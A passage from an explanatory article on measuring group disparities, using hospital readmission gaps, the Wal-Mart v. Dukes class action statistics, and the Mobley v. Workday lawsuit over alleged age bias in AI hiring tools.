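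The within-hospital measure compares dual-eligible patients with other patients at the same hospital, after adjusting for how ill they were, so it shows how the gap varies between hospitals. The across-hospital measure compares dual-eligible patients at one hospital with those at other hospitals, so it shows level heterogeneity for one group.

Two invented hospitals show why both measures are useful. Lower readmission rates are better.

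| | Dual-eligible patients readmitted | Other patients readmitted | Within-hospital gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital X | 18% | 14% | 4 points |
| Hospital Y | 22% | 22% | 0 points |

Y looks better than X on the within-hospital measure because it has no gap, but its dual-eligible patients do worse than X's, as the across-hospital measure would show. A hospital could also close its gap by getting worse for everyone else, which the within-hospital measure would count as an improvement.

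Neither measure includes the number of dual-eligible patients at each hospital, so even together they cannot give the pooled gap. Suppose 80% of dual-eligible patients and 20% of the others go to Y. The pooled readmission rates are then 21.2% and 15.6%, a gap of 5.6 points. With Kitagawa's averaged weights, 2 points come from differences within hospitals and 3.6 from composition. No single hospital could remove the composition part by treating its own patients equally, but a regional health authority might remove it by improving Y or helping more dual-eligible patients get to X.

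The within-hospital results come from a model that shrinks noisy estimates towards the average, so the published gaps vary less than the real ones.

### Regions or stores in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*

Courts have had to decide whether regional or national statistics are evidence about the individual workplaces where people made the decisions. In 2011 the US Supreme Court considered whether about 1.5 million women could sue Wal-Mart together over pay and promotion. The plaintiffs' statistician, Richard Drogin, compared the number of women promoted into management in each region with the percentage of women among the available hourly workers, and found statistically significant disparities. Wal-Mart's expert analysed pay at a much more local level and reported no significant difference between men and women at more than 90% of stores.

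In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to reject the nationwide class. Justice Antonin Scalia considered regional and national totals inappropriate because individual stores made the decisions, according to the law firm Goodwin (2011). A regional pay gap might come from only a few stores, according to the National Law Review summary *US Supreme Court Rejects Gender Discrimination Class Action Against Wal-Mart*.

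Scalia's objection concerns gap heterogeneity. Imagine a region with 100 equally large stores, where men's promotion rate is on average 2 points higher than women's. The gap could be 2 points at every store, or 20 points at ten stores and zero at the other 90. The regional average is the same in both cases, but the true gaps have a standard deviation of zero in the first case and 6 points in the second:

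√(0.1 × 18² + 0.9 × 2²) = √36 = 6

The number of stores with significant gaps also cannot show whether a gap is widespread or confined to a few stores. If each store had 200 men and 200 women, promotion rates near 40% and a true gap of 2 points, the standard error would be 4.9 points, and about 93% of stores would show no significant difference. Wal-Mart's finding of no significant difference at more than 90% of its stores is therefore compatible with a small gap at every store. Cochran's Q would be more informative because it measures how much the gaps vary beyond sampling noise. With 100 such stores, Q would be about 99 if every store had the same gap and about 250 if ten stores accounted for the whole gap.

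Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in her dissent that Drogin's regressions did show disparities within stores, and that the trial judge had already resolved this disagreement about method. If she was right, the regional gap was more than a composition effect. But an average of within-store gaps does not show how many stores had a gap, so her reply only partly answers Scalia.

Better statistics might not have persuaded the Court to allow the class action. Goodwin notes that Scalia's more fundamental criticism was that the analysis did not identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. Even if every store had a gap, thousands of managers could have produced those gaps for different reasons. The Court decided only that the women could not sue as one class, so the ruling does not show that Wal-Mart treated women fairly.

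### One vendor and many employers in *Mobley v. Workday*

An AI tool shared by many employers could be the kind of common practice that the *Dukes* plaintiffs failed to identify. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023, alleging that employers using its AI hiring tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the judge rejected the claims of intentional discrimination, but that the case is proceeding under disparate impact, which covers neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. Private lawsuits like this have become more important since April 2025, when an executive order directed federal agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement.

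In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim against Workday as a group. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) treated Workday's recommendation system as a single policy and quoted a passage in *Dukes* that would allow a class action over a biased test given to every applicant. Workday argued that its features could affect applicants differently at different employers. Lin answered that this happens in nearly every large disparate-impact case, and that "unit-level differences do not defeat the prima facie discrimination case" if statistics can prove the policy's net impact. She cited an earlier case in which Costco's expert wanted to analyse each region separately because some showed no evidence of discrimination. That court preferred a national analysis,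 partly because Costco's top management set its promotion practices.

Lin's order therefore focuses on the net effect across employers, but it does not specify a formula, and the choice of formula could decide the case. A raw pooled gap would include a composition effect if older applicants tended to apply to more selective employers. Averaging the gaps within jobs would remove that effect, but positive and negative gaps could still cancel out. Either figure could also reflect differences in applicants' qualifications, which Lin left for a later stage.

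Under the order, applicants belong to the group if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them and they did not get a recommendation. One of the tools rates applicants as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", so an auditor could compare those ratings between older and younger applicants for the same job. This comparison would exclude the effect of the employer's final decision, but it would not account for differences between the applicants.

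On 10 November 2026, after more than 15,000 people had joined, Workday asked the court to break up the group. In filings summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features using different training data, and that each customer decides whether to switch the features on and how to configure them. If that is correct, an analysis should at least separate the features. But different gaps at different employers would not rule out a common tool, because the applicants differ too.

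Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is little evidence about age discrimination. Everyone in the age group is at least 40, so their accounts show how older applicants fared but not whether younger applicants fared better. A better test would compare the gap between older and younger applicants at employers with and without the feature, while allowing for other differences between those employers.

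The data for such a test are hard to get. In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled them. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that the judge also ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's own bias tests. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that the data the plaintiffs did obtain contain no ages, and that their expert therefore did not analyse age.

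The court has not settled who is liable for the tool. In June 2026, Lin let claims under California law proceed and rejected the argument that Workday can be liable only if its customers are. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this reasoning a vendor can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. Employers may also be liable. Mills notes that since October 2026, Connecticut employers have been unable to defend a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool.

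In the most recent ruling listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, from early July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age-discrimination law. She will hear arguments on 9 March 2027 about whether the existing age group should stay together and whether wider classes can sue over race, sex, age and disability. To measure an age gap, the plaintiffs would still need applicants' ages, or a substitute such as graduation year, linked to the ratings for each job.
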